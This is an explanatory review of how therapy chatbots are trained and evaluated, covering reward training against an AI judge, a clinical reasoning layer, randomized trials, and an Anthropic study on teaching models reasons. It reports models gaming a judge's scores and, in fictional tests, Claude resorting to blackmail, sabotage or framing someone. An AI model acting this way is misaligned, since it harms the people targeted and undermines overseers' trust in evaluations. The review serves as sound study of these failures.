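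The therapist model held four conversations with each patient, and the software compared them with one another:

A_k = (R_k − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the four rewards are 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the values of A are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes every word the chatbot wrote in the conversation with reward 4 more probable, and every word it wrote in the one with reward 2 less probable. It reinforces a clumsy sentence in a good conversation as much as the rest of that conversation, and such errors average out only over thousands of conversations. The main run used 17,920 conversations, took less than four and a half hours and cost an estimated $700.

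Two CBT practitioners rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from about 0.9 to 3.4 on the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory. The average rate of safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. Both raters were coauthors of the paper, but an outside clinician who rated ten conversations of each kind found a larger gain, from 0.19 to 0.69.

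A model trained to raise a judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers therefore checked the judge against experts on 116 separate dialogues. Its skill ratings correlated with theirs at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.58 between two experts on the dialogues they both rated. The judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, though their own agreement was only moderate. On safety, the judge caught 61 of the 71 failures the experts had marked and raised 68 false alarms.

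There is little sign that the model simply gamed the skill ratings. Adding CBT jargon to the therapist's turns did not raise the judge's scores, two other AI judges also preferred the trained version, and the experts' ratings rose as much as the judge's did. However, training without the safety term raised the chatbot's safety failure rate to 43%, even as its skill score rose to 0.53. Using a scale as a reward can apparently worsen whatever the scale leaves out, and four categories leave out a lot. The researchers also confirmed that the judge detected medication advice when they inserted it, but it might still have missed Therabot's advice about infections.

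Another weakness is that simulated patients never close the app, so the reward does not penalize a chatbot for setting an agenda when someone only wanted to say they had a bad day. A high score also does not mean that a chatbot is better than a person. The judge gave 110 good sessions led by human counsellors an average of only 0.41, but those sessions came from a collection of motivational interviewing, a different style of counselling, so they were bound to score lower on a CBT scale.

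*TherapyGym* also offers the most direct comparison of methods so far, because it started from the same small model for each one. The scores cover all eleven skills.

| Method | What the model gets | CTRS score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt only | Two sentences of instruction | 0.20 |
| Real transcripts | Therapists' turns to imitate | 0.14 |
| Preference pairs | Its own better and worse conversations, as the judge ranked them | 0.31 |
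| Optimized prompt | A longer prompt that software revised using the judge's feedback | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for its conversations during training | 0.61 |

The optimized prompt achieved about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning without changing the model's weights, which counts against the view that prompts only work on the surface. The table somewhat overstates how well the last three methods did, because the judge that scored them had also guided them, but had not guided the transcripts. The table doesn't include dialogues written by clinicians.

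### An added reasoning layer

Limbic's clinical software is a "layer" that steers a language model without modifying it. The layer assesses what the conversation requires clinically, and steers the model little during casual talk and a lot during a structured exercise.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned each of 227 participants to a live, unscripted session with a plain language model, the same model with the cognitive layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymized transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what the therapist was.

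This design is better than most in the field because it used human participants and blinded raters, and tested the same models with and without the layer. Differences between those two groups can therefore be attributed to the layer. Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than models without it, and they also scored higher than the human therapists. The gain was similar for all four models.

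These figures come from Limbic's summary of the study, which appeared in Nature Medicine. Limbic sells the layer, and the study's researchers developed it. The summary leaves out the average scores, which makes 43% hard to interpret. If the plain models averaged 28 out of 66, the layer raised them to the usual threshold for competence, but if they averaged 20, it raised them only to about 29. It is also unclear how much work went into the plain models' prompts, and the *TherapyGym* result suggests that a better prompt might have closed part of the gap.

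Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used its app in ordinary life. Among those with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Nobody assigned the levels of exposure. The layer is most active in structured sessions, and people well enough to work through them may have been more likely to recover anyway. Some were also seeing a therapist in the UK's National Health Service.

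### Chatbots tested against each other

To learn whether patients get better, researchers have to give different chatbots to different people and measure their symptoms, because ratings of transcripts don't show whether they do. So far, researchers have done this on a small scale.

Kuta and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot that relied on prompts and some surrounding software. It followed solution-focused therapy, which spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps people find a small step towards what they want. The researchers asked one group to use it three times a week for three weeks. They told a second group to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, and a third group only filled in questionnaires.

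Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points more with the therapy chatbot than with questionnaires alone, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. The trial was much too small to establish that the two chatbots work equally well. Its planners had aimed to detect an effect of 1.24 standard deviations, about 1.5 times Therabot's published effect on depression at four weeks.

In the therapy group, 39% of participants completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers suspect that the extra steps needed to open the therapy app and the fixed structure of its sessions lowered completion. A chatbot that delivers therapy more faithfully may do less good overall if fewer people finish the sessions, and rating transcripts would not reveal this. None of the participants was in psychiatric treatment, and they were not selected for depression, so the result may not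 apply to people like those in the Therabot trial.

Woebot Health tested a narrower question in a trial of 160 people. Both groups got the same exercises for two weeks, including one on challenging negative thoughts. One group used a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies, and the other used a version that was entirely rule-based. The company gave the model rules to follow, such as not to diagnose.

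*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports nearly identical satisfaction scores for the generative version (23.5) and the rule-based one (24), and both groups rated their bond with the chatbot at 3.9 out of 5 at the end. But users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based one. The trial was too small to compare the versions on much else, and it did not report symptoms. Company staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, though by the rule of three, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in 700.

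The trial also suggests that researchers running larger trials should be able to compare two versions of a therapy chatbot without participants knowing which one they have. Participants in this trial did not know which version they had. When asked to guess, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group were correct. If they had only two answers to choose from, about two-thirds of each group guessed "generative", so they couldn't tell the versions apart.

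### Teaching reasons as well as examples

An example dialogue shows a model what to do without explaining why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what changes when the training text includes the reasons. The study came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and was about misconduct, not therapy. In a set of fictional tests, the model could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time.

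The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to the test, in which the AI always behaved well. The rate of misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the AI also discussed its values and obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test mostly taught the model to pass that test, and did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits that covered a much wider range of behaviour.

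Other training data generalized better. In one dataset, users ask Claude for advice on ethical dilemmas, and Claude gives considered answers based on its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it should behave. Training on three million tokens of this data improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the model also did better in the audits. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

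The Dartmouth team fixed Therabot's failures by writing dialogues that showed better answers to the questions it had got wrong. This closely resembles training on cases like the test, so each fix may have done little for other questions. In a therapy version of the advice data, a trainee might ask a supervisor what to do when a patient describes a rash. The supervisor would explain that a therapist can't examine anyone, and that a plausible guess may lead the patient to put off a proper test. The same reasoning applies to chest pain or a drug's side effects, so a model that learned it might handle those correctly too, and trying this would take little work.

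CBT dialogues already contain some reasons. For example, a therapist may explain to a patient that skipping lunch brings relief today but keeps the fear going. Kutasov and colleagues also used explanations the user could read. But therapists mostly explain techniques and rarely explain the limits of their own job to a patient, which is where Therabot made mistakes.

The comparison with therapy is limited. Blackmail is plainly wrong, and a capable model can recognize that once it thinks about it, but much of therapy depends on timing, and a principle such as "don't rush" gives little guidance on that. A chatbot trained to give reasons might lecture people when it should ask them a question. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far more capable than the models in the Therabot trial. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently, and they don't fully understand why some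 of their methods work.

Claude drafted the advice data, then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. If the same holds for therapy data, clinicians may achieve more by correcting drafts against a manual than by writing every line.

### What the tests measured

The table organizes the main results by what the researchers measured. The figures within a column are not comparable because some come from simulated patients and others from people.

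| Specification | Fidelity to CBT | Symptoms | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 38.1 out of 66, with 40 counted as competent | Depression 2.7 points better than with questionnaires only | No incidents reported in that trial |
| Real transcripts | 0.14, down from 0.20 | Not measured | Not reported |
| Reward from the CTRS | 0.57, up from 0.15 | Not measured | Failures down from 38% to 20% |
| Added layer | 43% above the same models without it | No randomized result in that study | Clinicians preferred it for avoiding harm |
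| Generated replies within fixed rules | Not measured | Not reported | No rule broken in 2,207 replies |
| Reasons and principles | Not tested on therapy | Not tested on therapy | Not tested on therapy |
| Clinician-written dialogues (Therabot) | The team's own ratings of an earlier model | Depression 3.5 points better than on a waitlist | 13 replies that staff corrected |

Even in the row for prompts, the fidelity rating and the symptom result come from different chatbots. Studies of patients are rare in general. The systematic review *It's Not Only Attention We Need* found 55 papers on language models in mental health care. Four of them assessed effects on treatment, and only two of those included diagnosed patients.

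Fidelity scores can't replace measurements of symptoms. "Good observable skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness," Herbener told Dolan. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a randomized trial with 540 adults, compared Limbic's app with digital CBT workbooks over six weeks. People used the app more than twice as often, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups. The workbooks contained real CBT, so this was a much harder comparison than a waitlist, and the app may have changed between the trial and the clinicians' high ratings of its layer. Still, Limbic's method, which had the best fidelity result from live sessions, has yet to show a clear advantage over workbooks in reducing symptoms.

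The Dartmouth group could test whether participants whose conversations contained more CBT improved more, because it has their symptom scores and the full text of their conversations. In *TherapyGym*, scoring a conversation with an AI judge cost about three cents. Therabot's 101 users were active on an average of 24 days each, so scoring one conversation for each of those days would cost less than $100 at that rate. Clinicians would have to check a sample of the scores, and the group would need to run the judge on its own servers or make sure that participants' consent covered sending the text elsewhere. A link between CBT and improvement would not by itself show that the CBT helped, because patients who are already recovering are also easier to do CBT with.
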